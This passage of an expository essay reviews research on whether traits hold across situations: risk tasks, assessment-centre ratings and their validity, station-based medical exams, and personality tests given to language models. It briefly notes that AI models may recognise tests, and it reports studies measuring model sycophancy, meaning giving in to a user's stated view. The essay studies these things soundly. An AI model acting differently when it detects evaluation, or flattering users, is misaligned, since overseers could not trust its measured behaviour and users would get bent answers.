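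Risk tasks correlate so weakly with one another that combining them helps much less. With an average correlation of 0.08, the nine behavioural measures in the risk battery have a combined reliability of only 0.44, and reaching 0.80 would take 46 such measures. Even an unlimited number would correlate with behaviour in one new task at no more than 0.28. Combining similar tasks does not solve this problem either. When Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one factor, the factor was not much more stable over time than the separate tasks.

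All these figures come from decisions about small sums. Frey and colleagues consider whether the usual payments are too small to make people reveal how they really feel about risk. They point out that questionnaires agree with each other better than the tasks do, even without payment, so small stakes cannot be the whole explanation. But nobody can infer from the balloon task how someone will behave when her savings or health are at risk.

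The source of the money matters as well as the amount. When Wang and Navarro-Martinez handed students €5, 15 per cent gave nothing to charity, compared with 47 per cent of those who had earned it. Students who later gave nothing to the collector on the square had given away an average of €1.96 when the money was a gift.

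## What assessment-centre ratings measure

The laboratory tasks whose results agreed so poorly were short, abstract and low-stakes. Employers choosing managers often use longer, more realistic tasks that candidates have good reason to take seriously. An assessment centre is a procedure in which candidates do several simulated work tasks over a day or more, while trained assessors watch and rate the same qualities in each. A candidate who plans better than her rivals in one task should also plan better than them in the others, so every assessment centre also tests cross-situational consistency.

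### How an assessment centre works

Suppose a company wants to use an assessment centre to decide which staff to promote to supervisor. Its psychologists begin with a job analysis. They list the tasks that supervisors do and ask people who know the job which qualities those tasks require. These qualities, such as planning, persuasiveness and sensitivity, become the centre's dimensions, which employers usually call competencies. A typical centre has about ten dimensions.

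The psychologists then write the exercises, which each simulate a task from the job. In an in-tray exercise, Grace plays a newly hired manager and works through the letters and messages waiting on her desk. In a role play, she meets somebody who follows a script and plays an employee whose work has recently got worse. In a group discussion, she and other candidates might act as a school board deciding how to spend a large gift. A typical centre has about five exercises, and each covers several dimensions.

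The assessors are usually managers from the organisation. In training, they learn what good and poor performance look like on each dimension, rate a mock candidate and compare their ratings. During an exercise they take notes on what Grace does, and afterwards they rate her on each dimension that the exercise covers. Her dimension score for planning is the average of her planning ratings across exercises. Her overall score is the average of all her ratings, although in some centres the assessors decide it in a meeting.

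The assessment-centre method comes from the selection of army officers. Dewberry (2024), in *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, traces it to Germany in the late 1920s. By 1936 the German army employed 114 psychologists at 16 selection stations. Candidates might be asked to teach soldiers to make a coat hanger out of wire, or to pull on an electrified spring as hard as they could while a hidden camera photographed their faces. Britain and the United States adopted the method during the Second World War. The Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA, used it to choose spies and saboteurs. In one exercise, a candidate had to build a small structure while stooges criticised and undermined him.

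Michigan Bell, a telephone company, opened the first North American assessment centre for ordinary hiring decisions in 1958. AT&T soon did the same, and Douglas Bray and colleagues also used the method in a long-term study of AT&T managers' careers. Twelve organisations ran centres in 1969, and hundreds did within a few years.

### The exercise effect

A dimension score for planning makes sense only if candidates keep roughly the same rank order on planning from one exercise to the next. Planning ratings from different exercises should therefore agree well, and better than ratings of different qualities in the same exercise. In most centres, however, the ratings from the same exercise agree better, a pattern psychologists call the exercise effect.

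The table gives average correlations from *Clarifying the Contribution of Assessee-, Dimension-, Exercise-, and Assessor-Related Effects* (Putka and Hoffman, 2013), a study of 633 candidates for promotion in a large American government organisation. The example uses two dimensions and two exercises.

| Ratings compared | Example | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same dimension, different exercises | Planning in the role play, planning in the group discussion | 0.22 |
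| Different dimensions, same exercise | Planning in the role play, persuasiveness in the role play | 0.61 |
| Different dimensions, different exercises | Planning in the role play, persuasiveness in the group discussion | 0.20 |

In the role play, Grace's persuasiveness rating would predict how well she will plan in the group discussion almost as accurately as her planning rating would.

In 1982, Paul Sackett and George Dreher drew attention to a problem with assessment-centre ratings by using factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. If centres work as intended, all the planning ratings should form one group and all the persuasiveness ratings another. According to Dewberry, Sackett and Dreher found that the ratings grouped by exercise instead.

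Filip Lievens and James Conway (2001) reanalysed ratings from many centres and reached a more favourable result, estimating that dimensions and exercises each accounted for 34 per cent of the variance. But Putka and Hoffman point out that the 2001 model did not separate dimensions from general performance. If Grace is good at everything, she will get high planning ratings in every exercise, and a model of this kind will attribute them to a planning dimension. In 2004 Lievens and Conway, with Charles Lance and others, published revised estimates from a model that replaced the dimensions with one general factor. General performance accounted for 14 per cent of the variance and exercises for 52 per cent.

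Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues (2011), in *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers*, grouped similar dimensions together because they suspected that many centres use more dimensions than anyone can tell apart. They combined analysis, judgement and decision-making, for instance, into a single conceptual skill. They then fitted a model with these broad dimensions, exercises and general performance to ratings of about 2,000 people at four centres: a German bank, an American utility, a drinks company and a master's programme for executives. This model described the ratings better than the other usable models at all four centres. On average, exercises accounted for 41 per cent of the variance, general performance for 14 per cent and broad dimensions for 13 per cent.

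These averages combine very different results. The correlations that Hoffman and colleagues publish between each rating and each factor imply that exercises accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the master's programme and more than two-thirds at the bank. Broad dimensions accounted for only about 5 per cent at the bank, which supplied more than half of the people.

Some of the broad dimensions are also hard to interpret. At the utility, which had only 88 candidates, the factor named "leadership" correlated positively with ratings of how well candidates confronted people, but negatively with ratings of leadership itself. The researchers squared these correlations to calculate the share of variance, so the negative ones add to the 13 per cent.

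### How much each part contributes

Most of these factor analyses used a single rating for each dimension in each exercise, either from one assessor or averaged over several, so they could not separate judgements that assessors shared from those particular to one assessor. Putka and Hoffman could, because two assessors had rated every candidate independently in each exercise, before any discussion. A different pair watched each exercise, so one assessor's liking for a candidate could not raise that candidate's ratings across exercises.

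They used generalizability theory to divide the variance into the parts below. All figures are percentages of the differences between candidates. The last two columns assume one assessor per exercise.

| Part | What it means for Grace | One rating | Dimension score from three exercises | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General performance | She does well throughout | 17 | 34 | 51 |
| Dimension | She plans especially well in every exercise | 1 | 2 | Under 1 |
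| Exercise | She does everything especially well in the role play | 35 | 23 | 35 |
| Dimension within one exercise | She plans especially well in the role play only | 23 | 15 | 3 |
| Assessors and remaining error | One assessor rates her higher than another would | 23 | 26 | 11 |

When two assessors rate Grace's planning in different exercises, their ratings have only her general performance and her planning in common, and such ratings correlate at 0.18. If one of them rates her persuasiveness instead, the ratings share only general performance and correlate at 0.17, so rating the same quality raises the correlation by 0.01.

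Adding exercises would not make the planning score a good measure of planning. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of 0.18 between exercises means that the company would need about 18 of them, each with new assessors, to reach a reliability of 0.80. Even then, about 94 per cent of the reliable differences in planning scores would be differences in general performance.

Jackson and colleagues obtained similar results from 2,917 British police officers seeking promotion, in ten samples ranging from constable to superintendent. When they removed the dimensions from their reliability calculations, the average coefficients changed by no more than 0.01. They could not isolate assessor effects, because they had only the ratings that assessors had agreed on and no record of who had rated whom. However, two earlier studies by Jackson and others, of shop workers in New Zealand and managers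 in South-East Asia, also put the dimension's own share of a dimension score at 1 or 2 per cent.

The other parts vary much more. In the police samples, general performance accounted for 17 to 59 per cent of the variance in dimension scores. In *What do assessment center ratings reflect?*, Ingold, Heimann and colleagues (2026) examined this variation in 19 samples with 4,963 candidates from various organisations. They estimated the parts with Bayesian statistics, which express uncertainty as a range of values, some more probable than others, and then combined the samples in a meta-analysis.

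General performance and exercises were again the largest parts, and Ingold and colleagues also stress the importance of performance on a dimension within one exercise. But every reliable part, including the part due to the dimension alone, differed substantially from centre to centre, as did the agreement between assessors. Averaging ratings into broader scores reduced these differences only slightly. An employer therefore can't assume that the shares in the table apply to its own centre, although the largest parts are likely to be in the same order.

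### Do centres measure competencies?

In 2008 Charles Lance argued that assessment centres do not measure the dimensions they are designed to measure, and that employers should stop trying to make them do so. Almost all the experts who published replies disagreed. After the generalizability studies, Dewberry returned to Lance's argument and declared it settled "beyond reasonable doubt". On this view, employers mislead people when they promote them or give them feedback based on competency scores.

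Several of Lance's critics had blamed the way centres were run, saying that assessors were poorly trained or gave only one crude rating per dimension, or that the dimensions were badly chosen. Dewberry replies that Putka and Hoffman studied a centre with none of these faults. Its assessors had 32 hours of training and used several behavioural descriptions for each dimension, and the dimensions closely resembled the six that some critics recommended. This is a good answer, since the dimension's own share of the variance in ratings was still only 1 per cent.

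Other critics pointed out that dimension scores predict performance at work. But a dimension score also contains general performance and performance in particular exercises, either of which could explain the prediction. A score labelled "planning" could predict how good a supervisor a candidate becomes even if it contained nothing specific to planning. To defend the dimensions, a researcher would have to show that the part of a score specific to its dimension still predicts performance at work after the other parts are removed.

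Another objection was practical, that employers need to describe people in terms of human qualities because they can't simulate every task in a job. Dewberry answers that wanting a measurement doesn't make it valid, and suggests centres that score tasks instead, such as coaching an employee or preparing a business plan. But the article concedes that a good score for coaching is less informative about tasks that nobody simulated. Employers who abandoned the dimensions would still need to generalise from a few exercises to a whole job.

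The evidence strongly supports the claim that assessment centres barely distinguish one competency from another. It gives less support to the broader claim that they do not measure competencies at all. If ten competencies exist but people who have one usually have the rest, a generalizability analysis will attribute most of what the competencies have in common to general performance. Putka and Hoffman found shares of variance that are exactly what one would expect from separate competencies that correlate at 0.94, and they note that the general part need not reflect a single quality.

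An employer can learn something from Grace's ratings about whether she is a stronger candidate than Hugo. But the ratings give the employer almost no basis for telling her to work on her planning because it scored lower than her persuasiveness, unless the employer means her planning in one particular exercise.

"Beyond reasonable doubt" also rests on a narrow set of studies. Dewberry relies on four, co-authored two of them, and considers their agreement striking. The larger synthesis by Ingold and colleagues leaves more room for exceptions, because the dimension's own contribution to ratings varied between centres. Overturning the conclusion would require finding centres where that contribution is consistently large.

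### Why ratings follow the exercise

The exercise effect could come from the assessors. If Grace opens the role play confidently, an assessor may form a good impression and also rate her higher on planning and sensitivity. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It would produce the pattern in the first table, because it would make all the ratings from one exercise similar but would not carry over to the next exercise, which other assessors watch.

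In Putka and Hoffman's data, two assessors who watched the same role play mostly agreed, which would not happen if each assessor's impression were a private error. Differences tied to the exercise that did not depend on the assessor made up nearly 60 per cent of the variance in single ratings, while an individual assessor's halo in one exercise made up about 2 per cent. Employers have tried to remove the exercise effect by simplifying the assessors' work, training them to common standards and having them agree on each rating, but according to Dewberry it persisted every time.

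Assessors can agree and still be wrong. Two managers who both mistake a confident manner for competence will give similar ratings, and if all the organisation's managers share this bias, it will also raise the general part. Laboratory studies by Lievens with simulated candidates suggest that trained assessors can judge behaviour accurately, but two of the studies used only four candidates.

The way assessors record their ratings may also affect the results. In a centre that Winfred Arthur and colleagues described in 2000, ratings of the same dimension in different exercises correlated at 0.60, and ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise at only 0.39. Putka and Hoffman suggest that a different rating process may explain this unusual result. The 0.60 does not prove that behaviour was consistent, because an assessor who has already decided that a candidate is a good planner might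 carry that judgement from one exercise to the next.

According to trait activation theory, which Tett and Guterman set out in 2000, people show a trait only when a situation gives them a reason to, so different exercises reveal different traits. A group discussion separates outgoing candidates from shy ones, while an in-tray exercise hardly does. The same dimension name can also cover different behaviour in different exercises. Putka and Hoffman give the example of influence, which may require good arguments in a group but rewards and feedback in a meeting with a subordinate.

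If this theory is correct, Grace's rank on planning should change from exercise to exercise in a different way from her rank on sensitivity. The 23 per cent of variance specific to a dimension within one exercise fits that prediction, but Dewberry suspects that it is an artefact, because most centres rate each dimension in only some of the exercises. Suppose assessors rate planning in the in-tray and the role play, and sensitivity in the role play and the group discussion. If Hugo does everything well in the in-tray, his average for planning will rise and his average for sensitivity won't, although he may be no better at planning than at anything else.

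This is a serious problem for anyone who compares Hugo's averages, but it explains the 23 per cent less convincingly. Putka and Hoffman estimated that figure from separate ratings, using a model that already allowed for how well each candidate did in each exercise. An excellent in-tray performance would raise all of Hugo's in-tray ratings together, so it should not create differences among them.

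The corresponding share of a dimension score in the police data was only 2 per cent, but Jackson and colleagues calculated it for four broad categories of dimension. Anything specific to a narrower dimension in one exercise went into the remaining error, which ranged from 12 to 38 per cent.

Even a real effect of this kind would not establish that trait activation causes it. Grace may plan well in the in-tray because she has dealt with similar paperwork for years. Researchers could test the theory by judging in advance which exercises give candidates a reason to show sensitivity, then checking whether sensitivity ratings agree more closely between those exercises than between others.

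Neither assessor error nor trait activation easily explains the largest part, the 35 per cent that reflects doing everything better in one exercise than in another. Lance and others think the ratings correctly record real differences, because some people are good in groups and poor in private conversations. Hoffman and colleagues' results give this view some support. Candidates at the drinks company also took a written test of critical thinking, and the table shows how their scores correlated with the part of their performance specific to each exercise.

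| Exercise | Correlation with critical thinking |
|---|---|
| Discussing a product-quality problem in a group | 0.27 |
| Watching a film of a production unit and evaluating it | 0.21 |
| Building models together in a group | 0.06 |
| Role play about an employee's request | 0.09 |
| Role play about an employee's performance | 0.02 |

Critical thinking correlated with ratings in the two exercises in which candidates had to analyse a problem, and hardly at all with ratings in the others. Assessors' random errors would not produce this pattern, but the correlations are modest and leave most of the differences between exercises unexplained.

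The ratings also don't show lasting differences in how candidates handle each exercise. Each candidate did each exercise once, and if one did badly in a role play only because she had slept badly, both assessors would still agree that it went badly. There was the same doubt about the science tasks of Shavelson and colleagues. A company could test whether the differences last by giving candidates an equivalent role play some months later. Until it does, the 35 per cent is an upper limit on the lasting differences.

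### Candidates who work out what assessors want

Candidates know that assessors are watching, and some are better than others at guessing what the assessors are looking for. Psychologists call this skill the ability to identify criteria. Grace may realise that the role play tests sensitivity and ask the employee how things are at home, although she would never do so at work.

Skill at guessing what is being assessed could contribute to several parts of the ratings. If Grace guesses well in every exercise, her skill will count as general performance. If she understands the role play but misjudges the in-tray, the difference will look like an exercise effect. If she notices that sensitivity matters in the role play but misses that planning does too, her ratings on those dimensions will differ within that exercise. The variance shares therefore don't show whether a candidate has a quality or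 has only worked out when to display it.

Some organisations tell candidates what the assessors are looking for. In Putka and Hoffman's study, the instructions for each exercise listed its dimensions because the organisation thought this was fair. The police candidates also received broad descriptions of the dimensions. The exercise effect was large in both organisations, so it cannot depend mainly on which candidates guess the names of the dimensions. Candidates may still have differed in how well they knew which behaviour earns a high rating. An employer could measure part of the effect of guessing by giving the list to a random half of the candidates and comparing the two groups' ratings.

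An employer may not mind if candidates adapt in this way, since a supervisor uses much the same skill to tell that an upset employee wants to be heard. But the ratings show what Grace can do when she is trying to meet a standard, and the employer may also want to know how she usually treats people when nobody is scoring her. Researchers face the same difficulty with AI models that recognise a test.

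## How well assessment centres and many-station tests predict performance

Grace's overall score is useful to an employer if people who score high go on to do better work, even though the employer may not know exactly what the score measures. To test this, psychologists correlate candidates' overall scores with a criterion, most often a supervisor's rating of their work on the job. In one large review, correlations from single studies ranged from −0.25 to 0.78. Part of this variation is chance, since most studies have only 40 or 50 candidates. The usual estimates of predictive validity therefore come from meta-analyses.

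### The early estimate and its corrections

*Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) combined 107 correlations covering about 12,000 people. The average correlation was 0.29, or 0.37 after correction for unreliable criteria and restricted range.

The first correction is the same as for the laboratory tasks, but it adjusts only for noise in the criterion. Supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and Gaugler and colleagues put the average reliability of ratings at 0.61.

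Restricted range arises because an employer has performance ratings only for the people it chose, who mostly scored well. Correlations are smaller in a sample of people with similar scores. If the overall score correlates at 0.40 with performance among all candidates and the employer promotes the top-scoring half, the correlation among those promoted will be about 0.25.

| Criterion | Number of correlations | Average | After both corrections |
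|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of job performance | 44 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Rating of management potential | 13 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Rating on the centre's own dimensions | 9 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Performance in training | 8 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Promotions, salary and other career progress | 33 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The centres were best at predicting ratings of potential, but this may overstate how well they predict performance. Most assessors are managers, and Gaugler and colleagues suggest that they may share with supervisors a picture of what a good manager looks like. Both would then give high ratings to a candidate who fits that picture, even if she manages badly. Promotions have the same weakness as a measure, because managers decide those too. There is less support for the explanation that supervisors had seen the centre's results and rated people accordingly, since studies where this could have happened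 did not find higher correlations.

Salary is at least a different kind of criterion from a rating. In *Assessment centers vs situational judgment tests*, Blair, Hoffman and Ladd (2016) compared an assessment centre at a large utility company with a test in which candidates responded to workplace scenes on video. Both still predicted salary over the following six years, and the centre remained the better predictor.

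### What centres add to cheaper tests

In 2003 Winfred Arthur and colleagues sorted the many dimension names that centres use into a few broad categories and examined each category separately. The categories' corrected correlations with job performance ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, and a weighted combination of four of them correlated at 0.45.

An assessment centre costs far more than a written test, so an employer also needs to know what it adds. In another meta-analysis from 2003, Collins and colleagues found that ability and personality tests together correlated at 0.84 with overall centre ratings, and suggested that the tests might replace the centres. Meriac, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions*, came to the opposite conclusion from 48 samples. No dimension shared more than 12 per cent of its variance with ability and personality.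 Ability alone explained 10 per cent of the variance in job performance. Adding personality raised this to 20 per cent, and adding seven centre dimensions raised it to 30 per cent.

The last ten points are less certain than they look. Meriac and colleagues took the correlations in their table from different sets of studies, and the correlations between personality and job performance came from only one to three samples per trait, with 60 to 174 people. Without corrections, the dimensions added six points.

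Six of the seven dimensions improved the prediction a little when the researchers added them one at a time. But most centres rate each dimension in only some of the exercises, so adding a second dimension score often means adding another exercise as well. The improvement may therefore come from the extra exercises rather than from measuring separate competencies.

### Why the estimates fell

*The validity of assessment centres for the prediction of supervisory performance ratings* (Hermelin, Lievens and Robertson, 2007) collected 27 correlations from studies dated 1985 to 2005, covering 5,850 people. The average correlation was 0.17. Correcting for restricted range raised it to 0.20, and also correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.28, well below the earlier 0.36 for job performance. Even this may be slightly high. Twenty of the 27 correlations were above the average and six below,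 mostly because of small studies, a pattern that would arise if some small studies with disappointing results had not been published.

Hermelin and colleagues suspect that modern employers more often invite only candidates who have already passed other tests, because centres are expensive. They had some indirect evidence from six of the studies, in which candidates also took an ability test. Scores on that test correlated at only 0.10 with job performance, whereas ability tests on their own usually reach 0.22 to 0.29 before correction.

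Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, then argued that psychologists throughout the field had overcorrected for restricted range. They admit they had used and taught the faulty methods themselves. Researchers can measure how far selection narrowed the range only if they know how all the applicants scored. Meta-analysts had typically taken a correction from the few studies with this information and applied it to the rest, including the many that tested current employees.

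An employer who tries out a new test on current staff will have hired them by some other method. Hiring the top half of applicants on the test itself would cut the spread of scores by 40 per cent, but hiring by another method that correlates with the test at 0.50 or less cuts it by at most about 10 per cent, unless fewer than one applicant in ten got the job. Such studies therefore need little or no correction for a narrowed spread.

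Gaugler and colleagues had made a different mistake. They recorded only whether each study had a restricted range, found that 90 per cent did not, and used 0.90 as the average ratio of the restricted spread of scores to the full spread. As Sackett and colleagues point out, this would be right only if, within each of the remaining 10 per cent of studies, everybody had the same score.

The revised validity estimate for assessment centres is 0.29, down from 0.37. Only about half of the fall comes from removing the correction for restricted range. Using job performance as the only criterion lowers the estimate to 0.36, removing the range correction lowers it to 0.32, and averaging in two reviews of newer studies, which each give 0.26, lowers it to 0.29.

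Researchers also disagree about the size of the criterion correction. Hermelin and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.52 for supervisors' ratings, Sackett and colleagues mostly 0.60, and Meriac and colleagues 0.90. These values would correct an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.35, 0.32 and 0.26 respectively. The 0.90 describes how well the items on one supervisor's form agree, while the two lower values describe how well different supervisors agree. Meriac and colleagues consider 0.52 too low, because the employees in those studies were too similar for supervisors to rank reliably. But one supervisor's ratings can be consistent and still reflect that supervisor's prejudices, so 0.90 is too high if the employer wants to predict how well somebody works.

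Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the advice to leave studies of current employees uncorrected for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues calculate that correcting for indirect range restriction would raise their estimate for assessment centres, 0.29, by only 0.01. But pre-selection can lower a correlation by more than the narrowed spread of ratings suggests. Suppose that centre ratings would correlate at 0.35 with job performance among all applicants, but the company invites only the top fifth on an ability test that correlates at 0.45 with the ratings and 0.31 with performance. The spread of ratings then shrinks by only 8 per cent, but their correlation with performance falls to 0.27, because the test has already removed many applicants who would have done badly both at the centre and in the job. If an employer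 invited every applicant, its centre might therefore predict performance better than the 0.29 implies.

### Against interviews and single work samples

The table shows Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's widely used 1998 estimates of how well each method predicts job performance, alongside the revised estimates. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a common scale. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job itself, so a mechanic might repair an engine.

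| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

An assessment centre with five exercises apparently predicts performance no better than one work sample, and worse than a structured interview, so adding tasks does not guarantee better prediction. A good work sample has the advantage of closely copying the job, but a supervisor's job is harder to copy in one task than a mechanic's.

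The comparison also involves different people in different jobs. In 53 of the 54 work-sample studies, researchers tested current employees, while candidates at a centre have often already passed several rounds of selection. The ability test's correlation of 0.10 in Hermelin and colleagues' six studies suggests how much this difference may matter. For a fair comparison, the same candidates would need to complete a centre, an interview and a work sample.

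The predictive validity of structured interviews also varies more between settings. Given the estimated variation, about nine in ten employers could expect a correlation with performance of at least 0.18 from structured interviews and at least 0.17 from assessment centres. An employer who mainly wants to avoid a low correlation has little reason other than price to prefer the interview.

Some centres predict performance much better than average. *Task-Based Assessment Centres and Work Outcomes* describes one for managers at a New Zealand service company that scored tasks instead of dimensions, as Dewberry recommends. Its ratings correlated at 0.42 with job performance before any correction. This is encouraging, but centres differ so much that we can't tell from one good result whether scoring tasks is the reason.

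### Similar exercises against dissimilar ones

None of these averages shows whether varying the exercises improves prediction. A company that already has a role play about an employee's poor work could add another role play with a different employee, or an in-tray exercise. Grace's ratings in the two role plays will probably agree more closely with each other than with her in-tray rating. On the traditional view, the second role play is therefore the better addition, because agreement indicates reliable measurement. On the other view, the in-tray exercise is better because it shows how Grace behaves under different demands, and her job will involve many different demands.

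Speer, Christiansen and colleagues (2014), in *Situational bandwidth and the criterion-related validity of assessment center ratings*, tested these predictions with data from three centres that employers were using. They used experts' judgements of the exercises' characteristics to identify which exercises made similar demands on candidates. They then compared how well ratings from similar and dissimilar exercises predicted supervisors' ratings of the candidates' performance as managers.

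As expected, ratings of the same dimension agreed substantially more when the exercises were similar. But across the three samples, ratings from dissimilar exercises predicted managerial performance better. Combining the ratings that agreed most did not improve predictions, and predictions worsened most when ratings agreed because the exercises made similar demands.

An assessment centre can predict performance better when its exercises correlate less with one another. Suppose a centre has five exercises, each of which correlates at 0.20 with performance. If the exercises correlate at 0.50 with one another, their average will correlate at 0.26 with performance. If they correlate at only 0.20 with one another, the average will correlate at 0.33 with performance, because each exercise adds more information that the others miss. Lower correlations between exercises help only if they arise because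 the exercises make different demands on candidates. Careless assessors would also lower these correlations, but each exercise would then predict performance less well.

Speer and colleagues come closer than any of the meta-analyses to testing whether dissimilar tasks predict performance better than similar ones. The advantage of dissimilar exercises appeared within working centres, so differences between organisations cannot easily explain it. But the researchers did not build pairs of exercises that differed only in similarity, so the dissimilar ones may have had other advantages. The criterion, a manager's overall performance, was also broad, which favours a broad predictor. A company that wanted to know only how Grace would handle employees whose work was poor might learn more from the second role play.

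### Case specificity in medicine

Medical schools had a similar problem with clinical examinations. A student might spend an hour with one patient and then answer the examiners' questions. If the patient had heart failure and the student had just spent a month on a heart ward, she would look like an excellent doctor.

In the 1970s Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka observed doctors working through simulated cases, and found that success on one case was a poor predictor of success on the next. Later studies typically found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 between scores on different cases. Medical educators call this case specificity. It suggests that diagnosis depends heavily on what a doctor knows about the particular illness, and less on general problem-solving skill. But some of the difference in a doctor's performance between cases may be due to chance, as with assessment centre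 exercises that are done only once.

One remedy is to use many cases, as in the objective structured clinical examination, which Ronald Harden and colleagues in Dundee described in 1975. Students move around a circuit of stations, spending a few minutes at each. At one station a student might listen to a patient's chest, and at the next explain a diagnosis to an actor playing a worried parent. A different examiner scores each station, usually with a checklist.

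McMaster University in Canada later applied the same idea to admissions. In a multiple mini-interview, applicants spend about eight minutes in each of a series of rooms, where they might discuss an ethical problem or deal with an upset colleague played by an actor. Kevin Eva and colleagues reported in 2004 that ten stations had a reliability of 0.65 among 117 applicants. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single station would have a reliability of only 0.16. The table projects this result to other numbers of stations, alongside an invented clinical examination whose stations correlate at 0.20.

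| Number of stations | Clinical examination | Multiple mini-interview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Real clinical examinations do about as well. In a 2011 review, Michael Brannick and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.66 across stations. Students' interpersonal skills were less consistent from station to station than their clinical skills, although scores for interpersonal skills within one station agreed well. Assessment centre ratings show the same pattern.

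Reliable scores are useful to patients only if they predict how doctors behave. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec who had taken Canada's national clinical skills examination. Doctors who scored low on communicating with patients later received more complaints that the medical authorities judged worth pursuing. Complaints do not depend on a supervisor's opinion, but they are rare, and many dissatisfied patients never make one.

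At McMaster, mini-interview scores were the best predictor of students' later results in station-based clinical examinations, while earlier grades best predicted multiple-choice results. The first relationship may be partly due to the shared format, since a student who stays calm while being scored by strangers at one series of stations will probably stay calm at another. In 2012 Eva and colleagues reported that applicants McMaster had accepted did better in national licensing examinations than those it had rejected who trained elsewhere. But McMaster also considered applicants' grades, and the two groups mostly attended different schools, so the difference cannot be attributed to the interview alone.

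### More tasks or more time

An examination with more stations usually takes longer and uses more examiners. If twenty stations predict performance better than ten, the reason may be the greater variety of cases, the extra hour of observation or the larger number of examiners.

Gaugler and colleagues' data provide a rough way to separate the variety of assessments from the time spent observing. Validity was higher in centres that used more kinds of exercise and other assessment devices (r = 0.25 across 104 results), but it was unrelated to the number of days that assessors spent observing (r = −0.02). Among studies that predicted job performance, observing for more days was associated with lower validity.

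This is weak evidence in favour of variety. The centres differed in many other ways, and nearly all observed candidates for one to three days. For job performance alone, the correlation between variety and validity was 0.19 across 42 results, which could easily be due to chance. Hermelin and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of selection methods, but they had little chance of finding one because sampling error could account for 84 per cent of the variation in their correlations.

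In 2005, Cees van der Vleuten and Lambert Schuwirth compared exam formats used in medical education. They found that oral exams and exams with whole patients could be about as reliable as short stations for the same testing time, provided that they covered enough cases. A circuit of stations is therefore a convenient way to sample many cases, but other formats can also do this.

A direct test would keep the total time and the number of examiners the same. A medical school could give half its students twelve ten-minute stations and the other half four thirty-minute ones, with three examiners at each of the longer stations. It could then compare how well each set of scores predicts complaints or the students' later work with patients.

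## Personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks given to language models

Researchers have mostly described the character of language models with tests that psychologists use on people. A model can answer a 300-item personality questionnaire and play text versions of card games and lotteries. If a score reflects a trait, it should stay about the same when the items are reworded, and it should predict what the model does in a task.

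### Self-descriptions and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first compared six base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models trained further as assistants. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire 27 times, with three repeats for each combination of three sets of standing instructions and three temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are). The assistant versions gave steadier answers on five of the six scores. Their scores also correlated with each other more as people's do. For example, higher conscientiousness went with higher self-regulation.

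The six assistants and six larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then did four kinds of task:

- deciding how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some cards win points and others lose them
- matching names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad"
- stating how confident they were in their answers to factual questions, and again on reviewing them
- answering a moral dilemma, then answering it again after a user had taken the opposite view

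The last task measures sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, which is more than expected by chance. However, only 52 per cent of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. The largest Qwen model, at 82 per cent, was the only individual model clearly above chance. Telling a model to play an agreeable character greatly raised its agreeableness score but had little or no consistent effect on its sycophancy.

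However, the results for each model come from comparing repeated runs of that same model, which differ only in instructions, temperature and random variation. This is like giving one person the same questionnaire 27 times and checking whether they cheat more on the days when they call themselves dishonest. If their dishonesty never changed, the correlation would be zero even if they described themselves accurately. The questionnaires also measured much broader traits than the tasks did, and broad traits predict single behaviours poorly in people too.

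The same research group addressed the second problem in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about the exact behaviour in each task, with items such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". The table shows how well the answers predicted behaviour later in the same conversation and in a separate one.

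| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Big Five scores hardly predicted the models' behaviour on the tasks, even when the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation. Specific questionnaire items predicted behaviour much better in that setting, but the model could then read its own earlier answers. When it could not, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall between their answers and their behaviour.

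Self-descriptions of sycophancy were fairly stable, correlating at 0.59 between the two set-ups, but sycophantic behaviour correlated at −0.02. The questions apparently acted as a mild instruction, and the model behaved differently without them. In ordinary use nobody gives a model a questionnaire first, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. The figure for honesty is encouraging, but a few models account for most of it, and the correlations again compare runs of the same model.

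*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 models with one another. Each model sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest, rated 15 statements about its own altruism, and made forced choices in 17 dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model advised a friend on whether to keep $100 or donate it.

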